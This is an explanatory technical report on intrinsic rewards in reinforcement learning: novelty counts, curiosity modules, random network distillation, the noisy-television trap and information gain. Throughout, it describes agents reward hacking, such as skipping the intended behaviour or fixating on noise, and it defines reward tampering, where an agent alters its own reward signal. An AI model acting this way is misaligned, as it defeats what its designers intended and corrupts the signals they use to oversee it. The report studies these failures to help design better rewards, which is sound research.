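# Intrinsic rewards from global activity and connectivity measures, and their vulnerability to reward hacking

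## What an intrinsic reward is and what counts as hacking it

An intrinsic reward is a number that a learning agent computes from its own experience and learns to increase, such as how badly it predicted what it just saw. The number doesn't depend on whether the agent completed a task. Researchers use intrinsic rewards to keep an agent exploring when its task gives it little guidance, and sometimes to let it gather knowledge and skills before it has a task. But an agent can often collect such a reward without exploring or learning anything its designer cares about.

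### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

Intrinsic rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a video game or moves a robot's arm, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in a state, which is the situation it faces, and takes an action. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The same action can have different effects in different states. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of stepping forward at the entrance to a bookshop, which leads in among the books if the door is open and to a bumped nose if it is closed.

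The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly rewards lose weight as they get further in the future. A reward of 1 received a hundred steps later adds about 0.37 to the return with γ = 0.99, but less than 0.00003 with γ = 0.9. The best policy for a given reward has the highest expected return.

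An agent can learn by trial and error only if some of its trials earn a reward. A common way to explore is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one now and then. This works well when nearly every action brings some reward, but fails when rewards are sparse. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the standard example, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms and scores only by finding an object or reaching an exit. Every attempt before the first score earns zero, so the agent can't tell which attempts were better. If reaching the first reward takes twenty correct choices in a row, each from four actions, an agent choosing at random reaches it about once in a trillion attempts.

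The designer could write a denser reward by hand, such as a reward for each step nearer the exit. Aubret and colleagues warn that such rewards often contain unexpected errors and usually take expert knowledge to write. In a maze, rewarding progress correctly also requires knowing the shortest path to the goal, and finding that path was the original problem. Intrinsic rewards are appealing because they can be dense without any of this knowledge, since the same formula applies in any environment.

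### The bonus and its weight

The usual method adds the intrinsic reward to the extrinsic one, the reward that the environment or the designer gives for the task itself:

r = r_ext + β · r_int

The intrinsic coefficient β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write the total as a weighted average, λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext. Dividing this by 1 − λ gives the sum above with β = λ/(1 − λ). Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the two forms describe the same problem, except at λ = 1, where the task reward disappears.

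An intrinsic reward with a small weight β can still have a large effect, because it can arrive at every step while the task reward may arrive only once. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can either reach a goal worth 1 after a hundred steps or stay beside a display that yields an intrinsic reward of 0.01 at every step forever. After discounting, the goal is worth about 0.37 and the display is worth β × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = β, so staying is the better policy if β is above about 0.37. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and recommends one that fades to zero once the agent understands the dynamics around it. A designer can also lower the weight on a schedule.

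Other designs drop the task reward and train on the intrinsic reward alone, which Ady and colleagues treat as the second standard use, alongside the bonus. Training then aims at whatever policy is best for the intrinsic reward, with nothing to pull the agent back toward a task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) uses an arrangement between these two. One policy explores on intrinsic reward alone, and the agent uses that experience to learn a world model, an internal simulator of what its actions lead to. A separate policy learns from task rewards inside the simulator and does the task. A bad intrinsic reward leaves this agent with less useful data. In the bonus formula, it can both reduce useful data and distort the final behaviour, because a single policy serves both rewards.

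### Where the idea came from

The term comes from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. Clark Hull's drive theory could not easily explain this, because it traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, or to things an animal had learned to associate with meeting those needs. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) recount the evidence against Hull's theory in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross electrified grids to reach one. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn to associate exploring with food. Most psychologists concluded that the urge to explore is built in.

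In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) gave a machine something similar. His system has a controller, which acts, and a world model, which learns to predict the next input. The controller seeks situations where it has learned to expect to learn something. Schmidhuber (2010) distinguishes this from his 1990 version, which rewarded the controller in proportion to the model's prediction errors. Pure noise keeps producing prediction errors, so the 1990 reward never runs out in front of a "noisy television", meaning any endless source of randomness. A reward for improvement in prediction should run out there, because noise offers nothing to learn.

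Whether a reward is intrinsic depends on why the agent acts, not on where the reward signal arises. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that all reward signals arise inside the agent, including the one for food, which depends on the animal's hunger as well as on the meal. Aubret and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting and a classmate who does it for the grade. For machines, they follow Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, who hold that an intrinsic reward compares pieces of information with one another without regard to what they mean. Prediction error fits this definition well because its formula is the same whatever the agent mispredicted.

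### Intrinsic reward as the outcome of a search

Singh and colleagues approach the matter from the other end. Suppose that the designer's goal is a score F, which applies to an agent's whole life. The agent itself never receives F. It learns from some reward r, and the designer is free to choose r. The best choice is

r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h),

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random from the set that matters. One candidate for r is a direct translation of F. If some other reward does better, the search will find it, and the reward it finds may well pay for things that F never mentions.

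Their first experiment shows this on a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in its corners. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens the box, it has one step to eat the food before it escapes, and an open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. F is the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning values to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function there gave 0.5 for having just eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. It gave −0.05 for most hungry states, but only −0.01 for being hungry with a box half open. This smaller penalty was enough to make the agent play with the empty boxes. By the time the food appeared, the agent had learned the way to both boxes, and it ran back and forth between them. The best reward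 function that rewarded only meals produced an agent that mostly stayed at one box and waited for it to close.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Rewards differ in how directly they relate to the goal, and eating relates to it more directly than opening boxes does. Their evidence comes from two toy worlds in which F was known exactly and a near-exhaustive search was feasible. Designers of intrinsic rewards usually don't know F exactly and can't run such a search, so they pick a formula on general grounds and hope that it would have done well in one. The framework is still a useful standard because it separates two things that are easily confused: the reward that the agent learns from and the goal by which the designer judges the result.

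### Entropy, mutual information and two kinds of measure

Most of the formulas that designers pick rest on two quantities from information theory. The first is entropy, the average uncertainty of a variable. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits, and entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

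The second quantity is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The last term is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the call carries 0.53 bits. If the friend calls at random, the call carries no information about the coin, however much the calls vary.

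These two quantities suggest sorting intrinsic rewards into measures of activity and measures of connectivity. The terms "global activity" and "connectivity" are used here only to group the measures and are not an established classification. Activity measures reward an agent for how surprising or varied its stream of experience is. They include prediction error, novelty (how seldom the agent has met a state before) and entropy. Connectivity measures reward it for how strongly things depend on one another. Empowerment measures the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations, predictive information measures the dependence between a stream's past and its future, and integrated information measures how much of a system's cause-and-effect structure is lost when the system is cut into parts.

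Activity and connectivity measures can move in opposite directions. Two fair coins tossed separately have 2 bits of joint entropy and no mutual information. Welding them together so that they always land alike lowers the entropy to 1 bit and raises the mutual information to 1 bit. Two coins lying still have zero of both. The two kinds of reward should therefore fail in different ways. Noise alone can raise activity but not mutual information, because noise that depends on nothing carries no information about anything else. A strong but useless link can raise mutual information. For example, if a lamp always obeys its switch, an agent could keep flicking the switch to maintain high mutual information between its actions and observations.

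Keller and colleagues sort 24 intrinsic rewards into curiosity, entropy and competency, and call their taxonomy an "organizational device" because some algorithms combine several mechanisms. Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology, which *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises, separates rewards concerning what the agent knows from those concerning its competence. Neither scheme has an obvious place for a reward that depends on the links among a system's internal parts, which is the main reason this report uses a different classification.

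Rewards for learning share features with both activity and connectivity rewards. Information gain is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Its expected value is the mutual information between the observation and the unknown facts, which would make it a connectivity measure. But to collect it, an agent has to seek out what is new and surprising, much as an agent with an activity reward does. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) offers the related hypothesis that an agent rewarded for learning progress, the rate at which its predictions improve, needs no separate reward for novelty, because it can keep making progress only if it keeps meeting information that its model has not yet captured.

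### Three failures

An agent with an intrinsic reward may behave badly for any of three reasons, and each needs a different fix. A bus driver whose pay depends on reaching the last stop on time provides an analogy.

A bus driver who is paid for being on time discovers that the surest way to do it is to drive past the stops where people are waiting. The company measured punctuality correctly, but the reward is wrong because the best policy for it is not the policy the designer wanted. Yu and colleagues mention this as a constant risk of hand-written rewards. Among intrinsic rewards, the usual example is an agent that settles in front of a noisy television.

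Another driver serves every stop, arrives late, and turns back the depot clock that records arrivals. This is reward tampering, also known as wireheading, in which the agent raises its reward by changing the reward function or the state or input that the function uses. Intrinsic rewards seem especially vulnerable because they are computed from the agent's own predictions, memories and observations, which its behaviour constantly changes during normal learning.

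Suppose the company now pays only for punctual runs that serve every stop, and locks up the clock. A new driver finds the main road closed on the first morning, takes a detour, and never tries the main road again, so the driver is late every day and earns little. The pay rule is fine, but the driver has failed to learn what it rewards. In a learner failure like this, the agent scores poorly on its own reward, whereas the first two drivers scored well.

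Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward while doing worse at what the designer wanted. The driver who skips stops and the driver who tampers with the clock are both reward hacking, but the driver on the detour is not. Tampering deserves its own name because a better pay rule would not have prevented it.

Experiments do not always make the cause clear. In the boxes world, Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept both boxes open even more of the time than the best one did, but the agent did not stop to eat. This looks like a wrong reward, although they observed agents at the end of a finite life of learning and did not compute the best policy for each reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) removes this ambiguity by working out the best policies mathematically in small environments, with no learner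 involved. Its results therefore concern the policies a reward favours, which a real agent may never find in training.

Calling a behaviour a hack also requires saying what the designer wanted, which may not be obvious when an intrinsic reward is used alone. Keller and colleagues judge exploration by how well the learned world model supports later tasks. Viteri and colleagues judge it by whether the agent's history could substitute for the experience it would have had under other policies. Ady and colleagues suggest that curiosity may be most interesting in a learner with no persistent objective. Whether a behaviour counts as a hack could therefore depend on which of these standards is used.

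Singh and colleagues' second experiment shows how closely a wrong reward and a failing learner are related in practice. An agent forages in three dead-end corridors. One has a worm at its end, which the agent can see only from the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of a different corridor. When the reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise, it matches the goal exactly. An agent given this reward still got stuck in most of the environments and did much worse than one that moved at random. Its world model treated the current observation as the whole state, so it could not keep track of which corridors the agent had checked, and it kept predicting food where the agent had found food before.

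The best reward the search found put a modest weight on eating and a large one on taking actions that the agent had not taken recently in that place. It raised the number of worms eaten by several orders of magnitude. Singh and colleagues note that policy-invariant shaping, a bonus that provably leaves the best policies for the task unchanged, could not have produced such a lasting change in behaviour. The forager therefore needed a reward that departed from the goal. They also note that the reward still had to include a term for eating, because without that term the agent would stand on the same square as a worm and eat it only as part of its exploring.

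## Rewards for surprise and novelty

The simplest activity reward pays an agent for visiting states that it has seldom visited. The agent keeps a count N(s) of its visits to each state s and receives

r_int = 1/√N(s)

A bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The error in an average of N observations is typically proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus shrinks along with the agent's uncertainty about what happens in that state. Some designers have used 1/N, which falls faster. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that a bonus this small cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

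Plain counting breaks down in a video game. A state there is a whole screen, hardly any screen appears twice, and so almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They compute it from a density model, a program that learns how probable each screen is:

1. The model gives the current screen a probability ρ, based on the screens so far.
2. The model trains on the current screen once and gives it a new probability ρ′.
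3. If the model worked by counting, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens. Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2, the same as for a screen that appeared twice in the first hundred. If it rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. A small rise means the model has already learned from many similar screens, so a screen can count as familiar even if the agent has never seen those exact pixels.

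Seeing a screen must not lower the probability the model assigns to it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which tries the method with PixelCNN, a stronger neural model of images, adds that the model's learning must slow down over time. Otherwise, even a screen seen a million times would produce a noticeable rise in probability, and its bonus would never fade.

Bellemare and colleagues set the bonus for Atari games to 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen and about 0.005 at a pseudo-count N of 100. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most published agents averaged close to zero, their agent learned within 50 million frames to move through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points.

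### Prediction error in learned features

A more direct way to reward surprise is to use a forward model to predict what the agent will observe after an action, and to reward the agent for the model's error. If the model predicts raw pixels, irrelevant detail can dominate the error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict where each leaf will be, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching them, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does.

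Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts a summary of the screen instead. At each step:

1. An encoder network turns the current screen s and the next screen s′ into lists of numbers, the features φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model takes both lists and guesses which action a led from s to s′. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and a, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′).
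4. The agent receives r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, scaled by a constant η.

Step 2 is meant to keep the leaves out of the features. The encoder needs only the parts of the screen that the action changed to recover the action, so nothing in its training pushes it to represent leaves that move whatever the agent does. Pathak and colleagues also want the features to cover things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but the inverse model doesn't ensure this. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that features learned from actions may leave out important things beyond the agent's immediate control.

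Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a 3D maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 for finding a vest. From the farthest start, about 350 steps from the vest by the best route, the curious agent scored perfectly in 66% of its runs. Neither an agent without curiosity nor one that predicted pixels ever succeeded from there. The plots are based on only three runs per method. In an easier version of the maze, the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The curious agent still scored perfectly, while the pixel-predicting agent did much worse than it had without the noise. The agent's actions didn't affect this noise, so features learned from actions should filter it out.

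In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies without any reward from the game. It was stopped by a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. Reaching the unfamiliar ground beyond the pit would have earned a high intrinsic reward, so the failure came from the learner rather than the reward.

### Agents trained on curiosity alone

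In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues ran this kind of agent in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without showing it any score. With features learned from actions, the agent collected more game points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. With features from a random, untrained network, it did so in 70%, which means that much of the benefit didn't depend on learning good features. In a separate run with 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent discovered 11 levels.

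The agents also avoided dying, although nothing penalised death. The researchers had removed the signal that a game was over because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without that signal, death simply returned the agents to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it gave them little reward. In *Breakout*, staying alive also led to increasingly irregular patterns of bricks, which were harder to predict. If dying had sent the agents somewhere new, the same reward would have encouraged them to die.

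Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity so often tracks the score because game designers lay out their games to lead players from one new thing to the next. But in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than a random one. When one curious agent played both sides of *Pong*, the rallies grew longer until they hit a limit of the emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the controls.

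### Random network distillation

Later the same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dropped the prediction of the future altogether. Their method uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that list, and the reward is its error:

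r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor is accurate on observations like those it has trained on and inaccurate on others, so its error works as a measure of novelty. In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly everywhere, which would end the reward even in places the agent had never visited. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training didn't generalise enough to remove the novelty signal.

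The researchers also cut off the task return at game over but let the intrinsic return continue into the next game, so that the risk of a game over would not deter the agent from trying a difficult jump into an unexplored room. If the task return had also continued, the agent could have exploited this by repeatedly collecting a reward near the start and then dying on purpose.

Their comparison included an agent with no bonus and one that received the error of a forward model. The scores are final averages:

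| Game | Random network distillation | No bonus | Forward-model error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

Burda and colleagues believed theirs was the first method to beat the average human on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run visited them all and completed the level. Completing it was rare because the last two doors need keys that the agent has to save by leaving easier doors shut. Opening an easier door earned an immediate bonus for reaching a new room, and the agent only occasionally discovered the benefit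 of saving its keys.

Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often stayed close to things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls". They tentatively suggest that such moments are more novel to the agent than safe ones because they are hard to reach and so rarely experienced. If so, this is a minor case of a misspecified reward, because the designers wanted the agent to find new places but it was rewarded for any rare observation, including a familiar skull so close that the agent seldom survives.

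Later work varied the details of this approach. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) trains the target network as well as the predictor. BYOL-Explore, a 2022 agent, predicts features that its own encoder learns. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) describe it as superhuman on hard-exploration Atari games, with a much simpler design than its rivals. Random network distillation has become a standard component. For example, *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), a paper on how agents lose old skills, used a public implementation of it for exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

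### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues found the trained forward-model agent going back and forth between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which explains its score of 400 points. They used "sticky actions", so the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't know whether its next step would take it into the next room, and this uncertainty kept its prediction error high.

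The agent had found a noisy television. Suppose the reward is the surprise of each outcome, measured by the forward model's probabilities. The average surprise then splits into two parts:

average surprise = entropy of the outcome + extra surprise from the model's mistakes

The extra surprise, or epistemic uncertainty, shrinks to zero as the model improves. Learning does not reduce the entropy, or aleatoric uncertainty, because it is a property of the world.

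Take a fair coin and a lamp that always lights when the agent presses a button. Suppose the agent's model gives heads a probability of 0.8 and also gives the lamp a probability of 0.8 of lighting. The amount left to learn happens to be the same for both, but the rewards are different:

| | Fair coin | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward now | 1.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Learnable part | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
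| Average reward once the model is perfect | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The coin gives more reward at the start and continues to give 1 bit per toss forever. With γ = 0.99, an endless series of tosses is worth 100 bits. The lamp soon gives no reward, and neither does anything else that follows a rule once the agent has learned the rule. Better learning therefore makes the trap worse, because the agent uses up every other source of reward sooner.

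The same thing happens with squared error. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 on every toss. Errors can also persist when the world isn't truly random. Burda and colleagues note in their large-scale study that this can happen when the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too simple for its task, or the learner can't observe part of the situation. Whether an error can be eliminated therefore depends partly on the learner.

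Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in the large-scale study's games, so they built one by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. The agent received curiosity rewards as well as a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents usually learned to reach this goal every time without the television. Adding it slowed learning drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after enough training.

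Learning features from actions did not protect the agent. A sudden change of picture is good evidence that the agent has pressed the button, so training an encoder to recover actions encourages it to retain information about the picture. The forward model can't predict which picture comes next. The white noise in VizDoom gave no evidence of the agent's actions, so noise that the agent can trigger is a much harder test.

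A noisy television can also trap random network distillation. The target network always gives the same output for the same picture, but the predictor must learn the output for each new picture, and a television can show a great many. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found that random events could still trap methods "previously thought to be immune" to randomness that the agent causes. An earlier version, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), describes how the researchers added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next frame with a photograph from a standard image collection. Random network distillation and the action-based features were both vulnerable, although both beat pixel prediction without the extra action.

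The number of different observations the noise can produce probably also explains a disagreement about visit counts. Pathak and colleagues hold that counting falls into the same trap, while Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite grid-world experiments in which counts reliably avoided it. A count bonus for looking at a coin soon shrinks because the coin has only two faces, but the bonus for watching a screen of random pixels may stay high because the same picture may never appear twice.

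### Subtracting the predicted noise

One older repair rewards improvement in prediction instead of error, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to measure improvement at this scale. Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the error and subtract an estimate of the noise. In their aleatoric mapping agents, the forward model makes two predictions for each pixel or other part of the next observation: its value, and the variance σ̂² of the outcome around that value. The reward, averaged over all the parts, is

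r_int = (actual − predicted)² − η·σ̂²

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. The model learns the variance from its own errors. If e is the average squared error at some point, training minimises

e/(2σ̂²) + (λ/2)·log σ̂²

A larger σ̂² lowers the first term and raises the second. With λ = 1, these effects balance when σ̂² equals e. For the fair coin, the model learns to predict a value of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and with η = 1 the average reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. When the agent meets something new and learnable, the error should at first exceed the predicted variance, so the agent earns a reward.

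The method assumes that the variance output captures only noise, but training fits it to all remaining error, including error the model could still learn to remove. An agent that learns slowly could then lose its reward for the things it should study. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from learnable error. They add that variance estimates may be unreliable on data unlike the training data, which is a serious limitation for an agent meant to reach unfamiliar places.

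The method nevertheless worked well in their tests. In the first, a model saw pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 was always followed by the identical image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A reward based on plain squared error stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the new reward became equal for both. The second test used grid worlds of four and six rooms, with an action that filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. This noise sharply reduced the number of states that the ordinary curious agent visited but hardly affected the aleatoric mapping agent. However, the researchers had tuned the settings for performance both with and without the noise, which gave the agent some help in handling it.

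In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the aleatoric mapping agent did far better than every rival when the photograph action was available. It used η = 2 in these experiments, which by the formula above makes the reward for a fully learned source of noise negative (−0.25 per toss for the coin). The agent therefore had a reason to avoid noise, not just ignore it.

### Curiosity in hindsight

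Jarrett and colleagues leave the noise out of the prediction problem instead of subtracting it afterwards. Their example is a bet on a hidden die roll. Someone who knows the rules, bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed one to five, which fully explains it. Someone who didn't know the rules could not explain the loss even afterwards, and would have something to learn from another bet.

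In their method, a generator network looks at the state, the action and what happened next, and produces a summary Z of the outcome's unpredictable part. A second network then reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and Z. The reward is

r_int = (1/λ)·(reconstruction error) + (dependence of Z on the state and action)

where λ here sets the balance between the two terms. The generator and the reconstruction network train to make this quantity small, while the agent acts to make it large. For the coin, Z can record which face came up. The reconstruction is then perfect and the reward falls to zero. The second term stops the generator from cheating. Without it, Z could simply copy the whole outcome, and the agent would earn nothing even for a rule that it had not learned. A lamp that always obeys its button is predictable from the action, so Z is not allowed to carry that information,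 and the agent keeps earning a reward until the reconstruction network has learned the rule.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough λ, this reward is never less than the learnable part of the surprise, and that it reaches zero once both networks are optimal. The second result assumes realizability, meaning the networks can represent the true dynamics and the noise. The proof also uses the exact dependence term, which a working agent must estimate from a limited batch of examples.

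The researchers compared their agent, BYOL-Hindsight, with BYOL-Explore and random network distillation in a small maze with four moving blocks, using three runs per setting. Without noise, all three agents got past every block. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two, while the others still explored the whole maze. Random pixels laid over a quarter of the frames made both BYOL-Explore and random network distillation perform worse. In the hardest setting, the agent could trigger the random pixels by doing nothing. BYOL-Explore did so endlessly, random network distillation again performed badly, and BYOL-Hindsight performed as well as it had without noise.

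On *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and no task reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. BYOL-Hindsight also did better than BYOL-Explore in most of the ten hardest Atari exploration games, though that comparison used only one run per game.

Both groups also tested their repairs on *Bank Heist*, an Atari game with its own equivalent of the noisy television. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks reappear at random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an ordinary curious agent kept leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. It scored well by accident, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Their repaired agent covered more of the maze but scored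 worse. Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration in the same game by score, and their trapped agent scored poorly while their repaired one scored far better. The score alone therefore can't show whether an agent in this game is exploring or stuck.

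## Rewards for learning

Subtracting the noise from a prediction error is one way to keep an agent away from a noisy television. An older solution is to reward the agent for improvements in its model, which requires measuring how much the agent has learned.

### Information gain

The exact form of this reward requires an agent with explicit beliefs. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about how the world works. The agent gives each possible θ a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. Information gain is the divergence between its beliefs after and before the observation:

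r_int = Σ p_after(θ) log₂ [p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)]

It is zero when an observation leaves the beliefs unchanged, and positive otherwise.

Suppose that a button controls a lamp, and the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either the wiring is sound and the lamp lights at every press, or the wiring is faulty and the lamp lights at random half the time. The first press can go two ways:

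- The lamp stays dark. The wiring must be faulty, so the probability of that hypothesis doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the agent earns log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- The lamp lights. The probability of sound wiring rises to 2/3, and the agent earns (2/3) log₂ (4/3) + (1/3) log₂ (2/3), or about 0.08 bits.

The lamp lights with probability 0.75, so the expected reward is about 0.31 bits.

If the lamp stays dark after even one press, the agent knows the wiring is faulty. It then expects each press to light the lamp with probability one half, so the average surprise is 1 bit per press, but its beliefs no longer change and its information gain is zero. The average surprise of the first press was only 0.81 bits, so a reward for surprise would rise once there was nothing left to learn. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* proves that, for a Bayesian agent, the learnable part of the average surprise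 equals the expected information gain. For the first press, that is 0.31 of the 0.81 bits, and the other 0.50 are noise. If the wiring is sound, no single press can prove it, but after ten lights in a row the expected gain from another press is only about 0.005 bits.

By its own beliefs, the agent also can't expect to collect more than 1 bit in total from this lamp, because its initial uncertainty was 1 bit. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that information gain falls to zero as the agent becomes sure of the dynamics. The exact formula still matters, since Viteri and colleagues show that some rewards for changes in belief can favour getting partial evidence in stages over getting all of it at once.

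### Approximating what the agent has learned

An agent playing a video game can't list every way the game might work, let alone keep a probability for each, so practical methods replace exact beliefs with something a neural network can provide.

Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), a 2016 method by Houthooft and colleagues, applies the same divergence formula to beliefs about a network's weights. Its forward model is a variational Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The true distribution is too complicated to compute, so VIME fits the closest one from a simpler family, and the accuracy of the reward depends on that fit. Beliefs about the weights can also shift without changing any prediction, because different weights can produce the same output. This concern follows from the formula, not from an observed failure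 of VIME. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds that VIME computes the information gain for only one step ahead and was introduced without a proof that the reward fades.

Another approach trains several forward models and rewards the agent where they disagree. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration by information gain, gives this reward as the variance of the models' predictions, averaged over the d features that they predict:

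r_int = (1/d) Σⱼ Varᵢ[f̂ᵢⱼ(s, a)]

Here i runs over the models and j over the features. For a fair coin, every well-trained model predicts 0.5, so the variance is zero. Where data are scarce, the models generalise differently and their predictions vary. Their predictions can also vary on noise until they have been trained on enough of it. If each model estimates the coin's average from its own ten tosses, the expected variance is 0.025, and it takes a thousand tosses each to reduce it to 0.00025. A television with many pictures could therefore hold the agent's attention for a long time. The models may also make the same mistake, in which case their predictions match and the agent gets no reward for correcting it. Training several models also takes more computation than training one.

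### Progress measured as a fall in error

Learning progress, the error before an update minus the error after it, is the approximation that takes the least compute. It needs only one model, but both errors must be representative. The simplest version measures them on the observation the model has just trained on, which can make the reward badly misleading.

Suppose a learner predicts 0.5 for the coin and moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each outcome. After heads, the prediction rises to 0.55 and the squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the learner earns the difference, 0.0475, as its reward. After tails, the prediction moves back down and the learner earns another reward. Each update removes 19% of the squared error on the latest toss, so the reward is always 0.19 times that error. It averages 0.05 per toss forever, although the learner makes no lasting progress.

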